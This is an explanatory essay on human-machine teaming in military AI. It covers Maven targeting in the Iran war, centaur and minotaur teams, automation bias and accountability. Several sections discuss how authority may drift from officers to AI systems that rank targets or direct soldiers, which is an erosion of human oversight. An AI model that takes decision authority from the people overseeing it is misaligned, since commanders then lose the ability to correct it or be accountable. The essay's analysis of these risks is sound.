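# Do people who direct military AI end up following it? Agency and accountability in human-machine teams

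## What it means to follow a machine

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, propose targets, warn of attacks and draft plans. Much of this software does not fire weapons itself. People read its output, and an officer with the legal authority makes the decision. Militaries call this human-machine teaming, and American and British planners generally picture the human leading the team and the machine as a tool, as Bode (2025) observes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Critics respond that a person who depends on a machine for targets, warnings and plans may come to follow it while still holding the rank and signing the orders. That person may also lose the independent judgment for which we hold officers responsible. These systems are already in daily use. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using the Maven Smart System,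 the U.S. military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, according to a Pentagon official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

### One officer and one screen

The U.S. air and missile campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. Maven, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, according to a White House count that Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

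CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes the steps an officer takes at the screen. Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar data and other feeds on one map. Computer-vision models pick out possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes. The officer selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the forces that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer then chooses among them, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Commanders can also request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, in order of strategic importance. According to Klare, the system processes damage reports after an attack and produces a new list within minutes.

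Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, stated the formal position in a March 2026 video: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). In the same statement, he praised AI tools for turning hours or days of work into seconds.

The officer can refuse any target, but the software determines which objects the officer sees, in what order, and how soon the next one arrives. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traced how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven. In exercises, the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The ultimate goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a line from that study in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams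 to probe 1,000 targets*. Spread evenly over 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds per decision. This was a goal rather than a measurement, and many tactical decisions are smaller than a strike, but a person working at that rate is working at the machine's pace.

Speed alone does not prove that people are following the machine, though. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. On those figures, software that did all the collecting would let the same staff handle some thirty times as many targets without thinking any less about each. The tenfold rise in first-day strikes that CSIS credits to Maven is within that limit. The fall from 2,000 staff to 20 is a hundredfold change, which suggests that people thought less about each target or that software took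 over some of the analysis as well. These numbers are too rough to settle the matter, but they show why informed people can disagree about the same system. One may see software that does clerical work and frees officers to think. Another may share the fear of Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House, quoted by Klare, that approval becomes "a mere formality".

### Authority, influence, agency and accountability

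Much of the disagreement comes from asking several things at once.

*Formal authority* is the recognized right to decide. In an armed force it belongs to command, which is the lawful authority to direct military forces and the responsibility for what they do. *Influence* is the difference that someone or something makes to the outcome. A list on a screen has influence if a different list would have led the officer to order a different strike. *Moral agency* is the capacity to weigh moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for the act. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision and to accept blame, face punishment or make amends for it.

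Each of these can exist without the others. A child king may be the lawful commander of an army while regents make every choice, and nobody would blame the child for a massacre. Ranking software can determine which of two buildings is attacked first, but it has no authority to give orders, no grasp of moral reasons, and no way to be punished by a court-martial. A cook on the attackers' base who hears of the attack and judges it wrong is a full moral agent, but had no say in it and has nothing to answer for. A state may pay compensation for a strike ordered by a government that left office long ago, although its present ministers decided nothing and philosophers dispute whether a state is a moral agent at all.

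Military cases are usually messier and involve a little of everything. Bode uses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for one common mixture, in which a person has little real control over an automated process but takes the blame when it fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. U.S. intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school, according to the preliminary military assessment that Klare describes. It is unclear whether AI contributed. Reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, although newer satellite images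 showed added walls and a separate entrance. If that is right, the reviewers had authority and were capable of moral judgment but did not know the building was a school, and the outdated maps may have influenced the outcome more than any officer or algorithm did.

An armed force that can show a human signature on every strike has established only that people held formal authority. If a critic shows that software influenced the choice, the critic still needs to argue that this influence led to a loss of moral agency.

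### The terms of the debate

Maven is a *decision-support system*, which is software that gives people assessments, targets or plans but leaves the formal decision to them. Such a system may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend what to do. Targeting is only one use. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has examined how similar tools could manage ammunition resupply and shorten the 72-hour cycle in which planners prepare each day's air sorties.

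With a human *in the loop*, a system cannot act without that person's approval. With a human *on the loop*, it acts unless the person intervenes. The American C-RAM, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, could pick and engage targets unaided, but doctrine puts the operator in the loop by requiring them to authorize each engagement. Comparable weapons leave the operator only a short time to stop them. Commanders use "in the loop" to reassure. "Humans are always in the loop in this process," Cooper told a Pentagon briefing in April 2026, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Literally, the phrase means that a human has the authority to approve an action. It does not show whether that approval ever changes anything, and Bode warns that a human in the loop can be merely ornamental.

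*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. An example would be a soldier who fires at a figure marked as hostile by a headset, despite seeing that the figure is carrying a shovel. Writers often stretch the term to cover any heavy reliance on AI, which can be sensible when the tool is usually right. According to Semafor, the Minab reviewers had no contrary evidence in front of them. If the failure was theirs, it was that they didn't look for any, so correcting automation bias would not necessarily have saved the school.

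*Meaningful human control* is enough control for a person to direct the use of force and be fairly held responsible for it. An officer with current images, time to study them and real freedom to refuse probably has it, while one with only a set of coordinates and a button probably does not. Diplomats and scholars at first applied the idea mainly to the last stage of an attack, when the weapon is about to fire. Many now also apply it to design, testing and use, because human choices at every stage shape what the final decision-maker sees.

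A *responsibility gap* occurs when blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for bearing it. Suppose a model labels a bus as a missile launcher, and the resulting strike kills the passengers. The developers tested the model carefully and could not have foreseen the error, the officer had good reason to trust it, and the commander followed every rule, so each has a decent excuse. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, someone is blamed despite having had too little control to deserve it.

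In a *centaur team*, a human directs the machine, as when a pilot sends a robotic wingman ahead of the aircraft. In a *minotaur team*, the AI directs the humans, as when a gun crew hauls and loads a weapon that software aims at targets it selects. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, who expects humans to stay in charge, coined the first term for warfare. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect AI to take over much of the directing, so they think minotaur teams are the likelier future. Scharre treats the C-RAM gun as a model centaur, but Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is already a minotaur, because an operator who is unlikely to overrule the machine is not directing it, whatever the doctrine requires.

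They also concede that the label depends on who counts as part of the team. A squad that takes its orders from an AI looks like a minotaur, but it looks like a centaur if the team includes the human officer above the AI. In the Iran war, elected leaders chose the war and its aims, so humans were in charge throughout if the team includes those leaders. Even then, AI may have influenced the leaders. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory.

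### What an army means by a follower

The British Army's 2023 doctrine note on followership defines the practice as "willingly accepting the influence of others to achieve a shared outcome". This is more demanding than the everyday idea of a follower as someone who has stopped thinking. Everyone from private to general follows somebody, but following is a temporary role, and a superior must sometimes follow a subordinate. For example, a colonel who crosses a minefield in a corporal's footsteps is a follower until they reach the other side, but keeps the higher rank throughout.

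The Army calls followers "moral agents" with the same duty as leaders to uphold its values, and it holds them responsible for their own decisions and actions. It expects them to think critically, use initiative and speak up. Their challenges to a leader can range from ordinary feedback to "intelligent disobedience", which means going against an order because the follower has learned something the leader does not know. In the extreme case, the follower judges the order to be immoral or unlawful. The Army also requires leaders to make it safe to object.

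The note adapts a scheme by the American academic Robert Kelley, which sorts followers by how actively they engage and how independently they think. Exemplary followers do both, while passive ones, whom the note nicknames "sheep", do neither. "Alienated" followers think critically but contribute little, and "pragmatists" adjust their conduct to protect themselves. The last type, "yes people", are energetic but uncritical, and are perhaps the most relevant to AI. An officer who quickly approves item after item on a ranked list would not look passive to anyone in the room, but might be exercising very little judgment.

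An officer can therefore follow a machine without losing moral agency. A follower here is someone whose goals or actions in a task come from another, and who may still judge, object and refuse. But the Army was writing about people, and parts of its account have no obvious counterpart in software. Its followers share a purpose with their leader and influence the leader in return. A target list has no purpose to share, and an officer's objection changes the next list only if somebody has built a way for that to happen. Consent is also awkward, because the Army treats following as a choice but allows that people may consent unconsciously, which comes close to describing an officer who has drifted into following the suggestions on the screen.

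### Where the positions divide

Experiments can test whether people defer to AI by measuring how often they accept bad advice, and operational records could show how often reviewers reject a target. Expectations differ even among observers who see the technology's appeal. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigor, while The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* warns that analysts must still know when to question the machine.

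If people who direct military AI do defer to it, the next question is whether deferring removes their agency. Patients defer to surgeons for good reasons, and the choice is still their own. This is harder to say of people who do not notice that they are deferring, or who could not stop under time pressure. The answer may also depend on whether obeying a machine is like obeying an officer, since soldiers have always obeyed officers and remained moral agents.

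Following a machine also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. Officials attributed the Minab strike to "human error in wartime", a phrase that doesn't identify who made the error. An analysis in Lawfare focuses on the institution, arguing that the U.S. military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the commitment. The officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the tempo and the company that wrote the software might also be responsible.

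Whether design or rules can keep humans in command depends on why people defer to machines. If the causes are poor displays, inadequate training or excessive workloads, an armed force can fix them at some cost. But if people defer because of the speed of war, a force that slows down to think may lose to one that does not, and any rule requiring it to slow down will be hard to follow exactly when it matters.

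## The view that humans will stay in charge

Paul Scharre has made the best-known case that armed forces can use the speed of machines without giving up human judgment. A former Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the first U.S. policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. In his 2016 CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, he calls humans versus machines "a false choice" and predicts that "the best systems will combine human and machine intelligence".

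On this view, machines are fast, precise and reliable, but brittle, meaning they fail badly in conditions they weren't built for. People are slower and make more mistakes, but they can notice that a situation makes no sense. Scharre's example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on September 26, 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Doctrine required Petrov to report an attack, but he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Scharre writes that an automated system in his place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

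Scharre splits the human's part in a strike into three jobs. The essential operator makes the weapon work, the moral agent judges whether the target justifies the harm, and the fail-safe stops the attack if something goes wrong. In Kosovo in 1999, one American airman did all three in a few seconds. He was using the camera in a missile's nose to steer it toward coordinates that headquarters had given for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he steered the missile into an empty field. The tape later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

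Scharre expects machines to take over the operator's job, and often to do it better, but he wants people to keep the other two roles. For that, people need more than a right to refuse. The airman could catch and correct headquarters' mistake only because he had a live picture of the target and a way to turn the missile.

### The C-RAM gun

Scharre's main working example is the C-RAM anti-rocket gun. Its radars find and track an incoming round, and its software aims the gun and marks off a no-fire sector around every friendly aircraft. In theory, it could do the whole job safely and lawfully by itself. But an operator checks that the object really is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorize the shot. One operator Scharre quotes says that operators "do not aim or execute any sort of direct control".

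Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. Each approval covers one engagement, so the operator can stop the weapon after an error instead of letting it fire until its ammunition runs out. The Army had reason to want this safeguard. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, both times with humans in the loop. The crews failed to prevent either shot, but they could halt the system afterward. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in the automation, and warns that humans are in the loop "in name only" without training and a culture of active judgment.

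C-RAM is good evidence that a human can serve as a fail-safe, but much weaker evidence that a human can serve as a moral agent, because shooting down a mortar round raises few moral questions. The operator mostly checks two facts, whereas an officer deciding whether to bomb a building has to weigh the lives of the people in it. The arrangement also works only if the operator has time to press the button. At least 30 countries had similar defensive weapons with modes that fire unless a human intervenes, and Scharre accepts these where attacks come too fast for people to approve each shot.

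### What happened to centaur chess

The word "centaur" came to warfare from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a human plays with a computer's help. The computer checked for blunders, while the human set the strategy, told it where to search and chose the move. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) recounts how these centaur teams beat both the best humans and the best machines in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Robert Work, then the U.S. deputy defense secretary, liked to tell how two amateurs with three PCs had beaten a field of grandmasters and supercomputers, according to a 2015 CNAS notice about Scharre.

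Adding human help to the best chess programs no longer reliably improves results. Correspondence chess is a good test of this because players have days for each move and may legally use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, writes that in 2017 he could still win with a prepared move that engines had missed. In the championship, he had only two more wins than losses, and one win came from an opponent's clerical error. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. This figure shows that humans have almost no room to make a difference, though they may still contribute a little, since near-perfect play would produce draws either way.

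In centaur chess, the human's last important job was deciding which engine to believe when two disagreed. A program now does that too, as the economics blog Marginal Revolution reported in *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). The best evidence on the other side comes from Shoresh, who paired a program that imitates human moves with a much stronger engine and found that such teams could, in principle, still beat either partner alone. But he also trained a network to recognize which partner had the advantage, and it outdid the expert. Even if humanlike play still helps, software may be better at judging when to use it.

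In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) give a test for centaurs, or human-AI teams. Let P be performance, H the human and A the AI. The AI helps the human if P(H+A) − P(H) is positive. The team has synergy only if it beats its stronger member, so that P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)} is positive. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies 70 vehicles out of 100, the software 90, and the two together 85. The analyst identifies 15 more with the software's help, but the team identifies 5 fewer than the software alone. An armed force that compares assisted officers only with unassisted ones will not detect that shortfall.

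Scharre partly predicted this in a footnote to the 2016 report. He wrote that humans already added nothing in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds per move, and that he expected this limit to lengthen until they added nothing no matter how much time they had. By 2023 he was saying that "the human just gets in the way" in chess.

In chess, unlike war, a player sees the whole board, the rules stay the same, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. The results of centaur chess therefore don't show that officers will also hinder machines. But centaur chess was the main evidence for the claim that humans and machines together outperform either alone, and it no longer supports that claim. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that when a machine is far better at a particular decision, a person has many more chances to spoil it than to improve it. They expect people to become more useful for setting goals,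 choosing tools and handling exceptions. These tasks may require different people, since Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments and found that skill at working with engines was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill.

### The pilot as quarterback

The Pentagon adopted the idea while the chess evidence still seemed to support it. In November 2015, Work made human-machine teaming a central part of the "third offset strategy", a plan to preserve America's military lead through technology. A CNAS announcement that month said hybrid teams were the best in chess and "will be the best in combat as well". Britain's Ministry of Defence published a concept note, *Human-Machine Teaming*, in 2018. The term also spread beyond robots. *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) urged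 the Pentagon to apply it to decision-support software as well, with Project Maven as an example. By 2025, most future operational concepts incorporated teaming, according to *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from Marine Corps University.

The "loyal wingman" is the version that looks most like a centaur. A pilot directs a handful of cheaper drones, which fly ahead to scout, jam radars, strike targets or draw enemy fire. Nurkin and Siegel counted active programs in the United States, Britain, Australia, China, Russia, Turkey and India. Scharre's 2016 report describes a similar arrangement, with people "quarterbacking the fight" from vehicles farther back. The pilot gives each drone its task and approves its targets, but does not fly the drones or handle their routine work. Unlike a quarterback, who can see the field, the pilot may know a target only through what the drones send back.

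The pilot also may not decide what a drone does if the enemy jams the radio link. Scharre describes three settings. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a human has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets on its own. Someone has to choose the setting before the link breaks, and it may be an engineer or a general rather than the pilot. The pilot may not even be in charge of the drones. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* examines who should control the U.S. version, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

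One person may also be unable to keep up with several drones while flying a fighter. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015), Scharre suggested that cognitive enhancement might be essential for handling so much data. Brain-computer interfaces for pilots are one candidate.

### Centaurs by level of command

Writers at West Point's Modern War Institute have since narrowed this view. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, who teach at the Army War College, expect machines to direct people in much of the fighting, because speed wins there and human involvement slows things down. They think this may be appropriate at the tactical level (the individual battle) and the operational level (the campaign). They want humans to stay in charge at the strategic level, where leaders decide whether to start a war and how to end it. Their "strategic centaur" is a senior leader who uses AI to think faster but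 still makes the decisions.

In a later article, Barry and Wilcox are more wary. They coin the term "minotaur drift" for people under pressure handing authority to machines that were supposed to have human oversight. They would now allow this handover below the strategic level only where a commander has deliberately chosen it. Their revised model, the "neocentaur", pairs people at every level with AI that combines language models and rule-based software, so that the same question gets the same answer. Such a system could work out in seconds how long a brigade needs to reach its objective and how much fuel it will burn, which takes a good planner several hours. But they would keep some planning staffs away from language models that draft whole courses of action. A division operations officer told one of them that in a crisis it is often easier "to edit than create", and they fear that a staff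 that only edits will stop producing its own ideas.

Barry and Wilcox see the greatest danger in division and corps headquarters, where the 18th Airborne Corps also used Maven. They report that their model has done well in classrooms and wargames, but they give no figures. They also come close to stating a problem with dividing the work by level. They write that small-unit leaders are becoming strategic leaders, because events at the front can change the course of a war. If so, a general who keeps every strategic decision may still spend the war dealing with the consequences of tactical decisions that machines made.

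### Scharre's reply to the minotaur argument

Scharre and Robert Sparrow discussed the matter in *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (2023), an Army War College podcast episode. Sparrow argued that software may come to direct people because it is better at planning than at physical work. Scharre called this image compelling and "kind of creepy", and treated it as a warning about a future that people could still avoid.

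His main reply was that a machine's superior performance does not settle who should decide. If all we want from a driver is safety, we should let the machine drive once it is safer. But he thinks there may be other tasks that people should keep, even if a machine could do them well. His leading candidate is decisions about the use of force, since he considers them the essence of the military profession. He also argued that adopting a technology is a human choice. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently.

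This claim differs from the one Scharre made in 2016, that humans belonged in the team because it would perform better with them. He now holds that they belong there for some decisions even if the team performs no better, or somewhat worse. The new claim is harder to refute, because no chess result bears on it, but it is also harder for an army that is afraid of losing to act on. Scharre admits the tension and says that a country that neglects its defense could cease to exist. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he saw "strong competitive pressures to take humans out of the loop" in some situations. He compared a future commander to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but, unlike a quarterback, cannot intervene in real time.

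In the 2023 exchange, Scharre also said that armed forces were adopting AI much more slowly than their rhetoric implied, and estimated that AI made up about 1 percent of the U.S. defense budget. Maven's spread since then suggests that adoption has sped up.

### Which weaknesses remain in late 2026

The oldest assumption, that AI is clever only in narrow tasks, no longer holds. Scharre qualified it even in 2015, writing that machines would lack flexible general intelligence "barring major advances" in fields such as neural networks. Those advances came, and by 2023 he was pointing to GPT-4's human-level scores on the bar exam. Models have improved a great deal since.

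Barry and Wilcox make a stronger claim about creativity, that generative AI cannot do abductive reasoning (working out the best explanation for something unfamiliar) and will tend to suppress new ideas. This looks wrong about AI in general. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers took concepts missing from human games from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, whose performance improved. Scharre himself suggests asking an AI to argue that a missile warning is a false alarm and to list the innocent explanations that officers should check, which is abductive reasoning much like Petrov's.

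The worry about reliability has held up better. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer suggested that a modern language model might have judged as well as Petrov, Scharre answered, "They might, maybe. But how reliably would be the question." Nobody has data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test such a system, and an enemy will try to fool it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, similarly argues that current models are fragile, and that in autonomous weapons this is most dangerous in the conditions where armed forces most want autonomy. Scharre's more ordinary example is a man in a dark alley. With enough photographs, software can learn to tell a rifle from a rake better than people can. But whether a man with a rifle is an enemy depends on much else, including whether civilians in the area carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits.

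Still, the human may be unreliable too. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at about even, and no officer has practiced on real nuclear attacks either. There is little evidence about which combination of human and machine does best. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies, of which only seven tested for synergy between humans and AI, and none of those seven tested language models.

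The assumption about responsibility does not depend on AI being weak, because a court-martial cannot punish software, however good it becomes. That is a reason to give a person the decision, but it does not ensure that the person will exercise judgment. The Patriot crews in 2003, for example, had the authority to hold fire but trusted the machine.

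## The view that AI will direct humans

Scharre treats misplaced trust like the Patriot crews' as a fault that training and good design can correct. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke expect people to trust machines more and more, often for good reason. They argued in 2023 that armed forces will be able to replace the people who direct a task before the people who carry it out. Their reason is that software is already good at much of the thinking in war, while robots are still bad at most of the physical work on land and at sea.

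### Heads before bodies

Sparrow and Henschke write that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies." Machines turned out to have more trouble with things a child can do, such as climbing stairs or finding a cup in a cluttered office, than with chess and mathematics. Early AI researchers had expected chess and mathematics to be hard for machines because people find them hard.

They think military planners have missed this because of the success of drones. A drone in the air meets few obstacles and does not have to pick anything up. On land, machines have to cope with mud, snow and forest, and people still have to move guns into place, build defenses and clear houses. On a ship, software could choose the route, run the air defenses and rank targets, but people would still load the weapons and service the engines. In a debate with Scharre on the U.S. Army War College's *Conversations on Strategy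 Podcast* (2023), Sparrow imagined a submarine with one or two mechanics who grease the engines and reload torpedoes while an onboard computer decides what to attack.

Scharre doubts that machines can recognize the context that makes a target lawful. Sparrow and Henschke reply that context sometimes makes the decision easier. In a particular battle, every enemy tank, submarine or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and software can distinguish these from civilian objects. Their argument is more convincing at sea or in open desert than in a city, where it is often hard to know who is inside a building.

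They expect AI to reach higher ranks eventually. Software can learn a wargame by playing it repeatedly, and they think the main obstacle to an AI general is that simulations do not yet represent real units and terrain accurately. Scharre supported part of this view in the debate. In computer games such as StarCraft II, AI players command the same units as human players, so their advantage comes from how they process information and make decisions. He said they are "basically invincible" in small-unit tactics unless the developers slow them down.

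Sparrow and Henschke's best evidence comes from civilian work. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides which goods to ship, and handheld devices direct workers to each item. The system stores goods wherever workers can collect them fastest rather than in fixed places, so nobody could find them without it. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes assigned by logistics software. Sensors track their speed and performance, and some drivers incur automatic penalties. Sparrow and Henschke think these arrangements spread mainly because they were easier to build than alternatives such as self-driving trucks, but also because they reduce road deaths.

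These cases show that software can direct large numbers of people when the work is repetitive and nobody is trying to sabotage it. They are good evidence about military stores and deliveries, where Sparrow and Henschke think minotaur teams are likely at the very least, but weaker evidence about combat.

### Target allocation in Ukraine

For combat, Sparrow and Henschke point to reports from 2022 that Ukraine had taken significant steps toward letting computers allocate targets. The program, GIS Arta, works rather like a taxi app. According to New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023), artillery units mark themselves as available, while drones, radars, satellites and observers with phones supply the targets. A user selects a target on a touchscreen, and the program highlights the batteries within range, taking into account which munitions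 suit the target. Getting from a sighting to a fire mission can take as little as 30 to 45 seconds.

In that description, a person picks the target and the software works out who could hit it, so this is not a full minotaur team.

Ukraine has since added a similar tool, Target Hub, to its battle-management system, Delta. A scout or drone operator enters a target, Delta lists the friendly units that could strike it, and a command then goes to one of them. Ukraine's 8th Corps tested the tool in combat for two months. It replaced written reports that went up the chain of command and sometimes took three days to produce a decision, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes*. Those three days included a superior's judgment as well as paperwork. Some of that authority may have moved to people nearer the front rather than to the software. This is uncertain because the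 Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* says that targets can be prioritized but not whether a person or a program ranks them.

Software can also influence what crews aim for without giving them instructions. Delta confirms strikes for a bonus program that rewards the most successful drone teams, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Officials run the program, so humans ultimately set the goals. But a team that chose its targets to earn points would be following a score, much as truck drivers adjust to automatic penalties.

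### How advice becomes an order

Sparrow and Henschke begin their account of how advice becomes orders with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a mixed-reality headset for infantry that the U.S. Army was developing from Microsoft's HoloLens. In 2022, the Army asked companies about adding AI that could detect targets, make tactical predictions and serve as a "digital battlefield assistant".

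They doubt that such an AI would remain an assistant for long. Suppose the headset marks a figure in a doorway as a threat. The soldier has often seen it be right and is inclined to believe it. The warning may also draw on drones and other soldiers' cameras, which show things the soldier cannot see. A soldier who wrongly ignores it may get the whole squad killed. They write that the AI's advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

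Advice has psychological force if soldiers feel unable to ignore it, normative force if they ought to follow it, and institutional force if the army punishes them when they don't. Experiments on deference mostly bear on psychological force. Sparrow and Henschke claim that soldiers will often be right to defer, which would make "automation bias" the wrong name for what they are doing. But even excellent advice is still advice if refusing it carries no penalty. It becomes more like an order if the army chooses to begin every inquiry by asking why the squad leader overrode the AI.

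Trust may also grow more slowly than people who hold this view expect. Konaev's chapter on human-machine teams, *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, cites conflicting research. People often accept a machine's decisions without question when they cannot work out what influenced those decisions, but some scholars think soldiers will distrust systems too complex to understand. Scharre observed that chess and Go programs sometimes make moves whose value human players see only much later in the game. He could imagine armed forces being very hesitant about something "spooky and weird", even if it paid off in the long run.

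Sparrow and Henschke expect competition to weaken much of this reluctance. They are troubled by the idea of machines sending people to their deaths, but think the military case for minotaur teams is strong because they could win battles and reduce friendly fire. If a force that leaves more decisions to AI keeps winning, its rivals will feel pressure to copy it. Sparrow added in the debate that merely believing the enemy has left more decisions to AI may be enough to create this pressure. He also doubted that an armed force could easily reverse the change, since human generals who no longer fight real wars would lose the skill to take over again.

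### When deferring is reasonable

Invented numbers can illustrate when Sparrow and Henschke's soldier would be right to defer. Suppose software recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. A human reviewer blocks 60 percent of the wrong ones, but also 10 percent of the right ones.

| | Accept every recommendation | Use the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes | 50 | 20 |
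| Genuine targets missed | 0 | 95 |
| Total errors | 50 | 115 |
| Cost if a wrongful strike counts as 10 missed targets | 500 | 295 |

The reviewer more than doubles the number of errors, because there are many good recommendations and the reviewer blocks some of them by mistake. But bombing a school is much worse than missing a truck. If a wrongful strike counts ten times as much as a missed target, the reviewer reduces the total harm by about two-fifths. An army that counted only errors would miss this benefit and conclude that people should stop interfering.

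More generally, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *b* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer blocks, *f* the share of right ones that the reviewer blocks, and *w* the number of missed targets that one wrongful strike is worth. Review lowers the cost when

*w* × *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *f*.

With the figures above, that means *w* has to be greater than about 3.2. It may well be lower for a soldier in a firefight. If the missed target is a gunner about to fire on the squad, missing it may be as bad as a wrongful strike, and the reviewer then raises the harm from 50 to 115. For an officer who spends weeks choosing buildings to bomb, *w* will usually be above 3.2. The same person, with the same software and skill, could therefore be right to defer in one job and wrong to defer in the other.

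The balance also shifts as the software improves. If only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and *w* is still 10, weighted errors total 100 when everything is accepted and 139 with the same reviewer. But a more selective reviewer, who blocks 30 percent of the wrong recommendations and only 1 percent of the right ones, would reduce the total to about 80. So better software is a reason to overrule it less often and on stronger evidence, but not to stop overruling it. That evidence usually has to come from outside the software, because a reviewer who sees only what the software has already used will struggle to catch its mistakes.

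A real army would have trouble estimating these numbers. It often never learns whether a target it spared was genuine, and it may not find out whom a strike killed. But it will notice if an enemy unit that an officer spared later kills the army's troops. Officers may therefore feel pressure to approve strikes even when the weights favor refusing them. If so, Sparrow and Henschke's prediction could come true in cases where their justification for it does not apply.

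### Who was in command of the U-2

Since the label depends on who counts as part of the team, a team can be a minotaur at one level and a centaur at another. For example, the ground crew that refuels, rearms and repairs an "autonomous" weapon at its base serves a machine, even if a human officer decided where the weapon could attack. A Ukrainian gun crew that gets one job after another from an app may feel that software is in charge, while the person selecting the targets does not.

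An Air Force official and a pilot described an AI's authority on the same test flight differently. On December 15, 2020, a U-2 spy plane from Beale Air Force Base in California flew with ARTUµ, an AI program adapted from software that plays chess and Go. During a simulated missile strike, the AI searched for enemy launchers while the pilot searched for threatening aircraft, using the same radar. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) quotes Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, as saying that the AI made the final decision about how to use the radar "with no pilot override". In The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*, Roper calls the program "the mission commander". The pilot, identified only by the call sign Vudu, described the AI's role as "very narrow" and said, "For the most part I was still very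 much the pilot in command."

Both descriptions fit, because the AI controlled the radar while the pilot flew the plane. The plane's software cut the AI off from its other systems. Roper compared this to a breaker box, with switches that let people decide in advance what the AI may not control. Although ARTUµ was not a commander in the legal sense, its one decision, how to use the radar, could matter a great deal to the pilot, because a radar searching for missiles may not be searching for the aircraft that could shoot the pilot down.

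The flight is weak evidence of how such a team would do in combat. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Old Dog Teaches DOD New Tricks*, the AI's opponent was another algorithm, in a scenario that a team at Beale had designed specially after Roper challenged them only two months earlier.

In an ordinary organization, AI can end up in command without anyone announcing it. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) applies the minotaur idea to cases such as a hospital where AI sets the default order for treating patients and clinicians keep a limited override. Leaders there may believe that human oversight is strong even though the AI is making most of the choices. The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not measure how often this happens.

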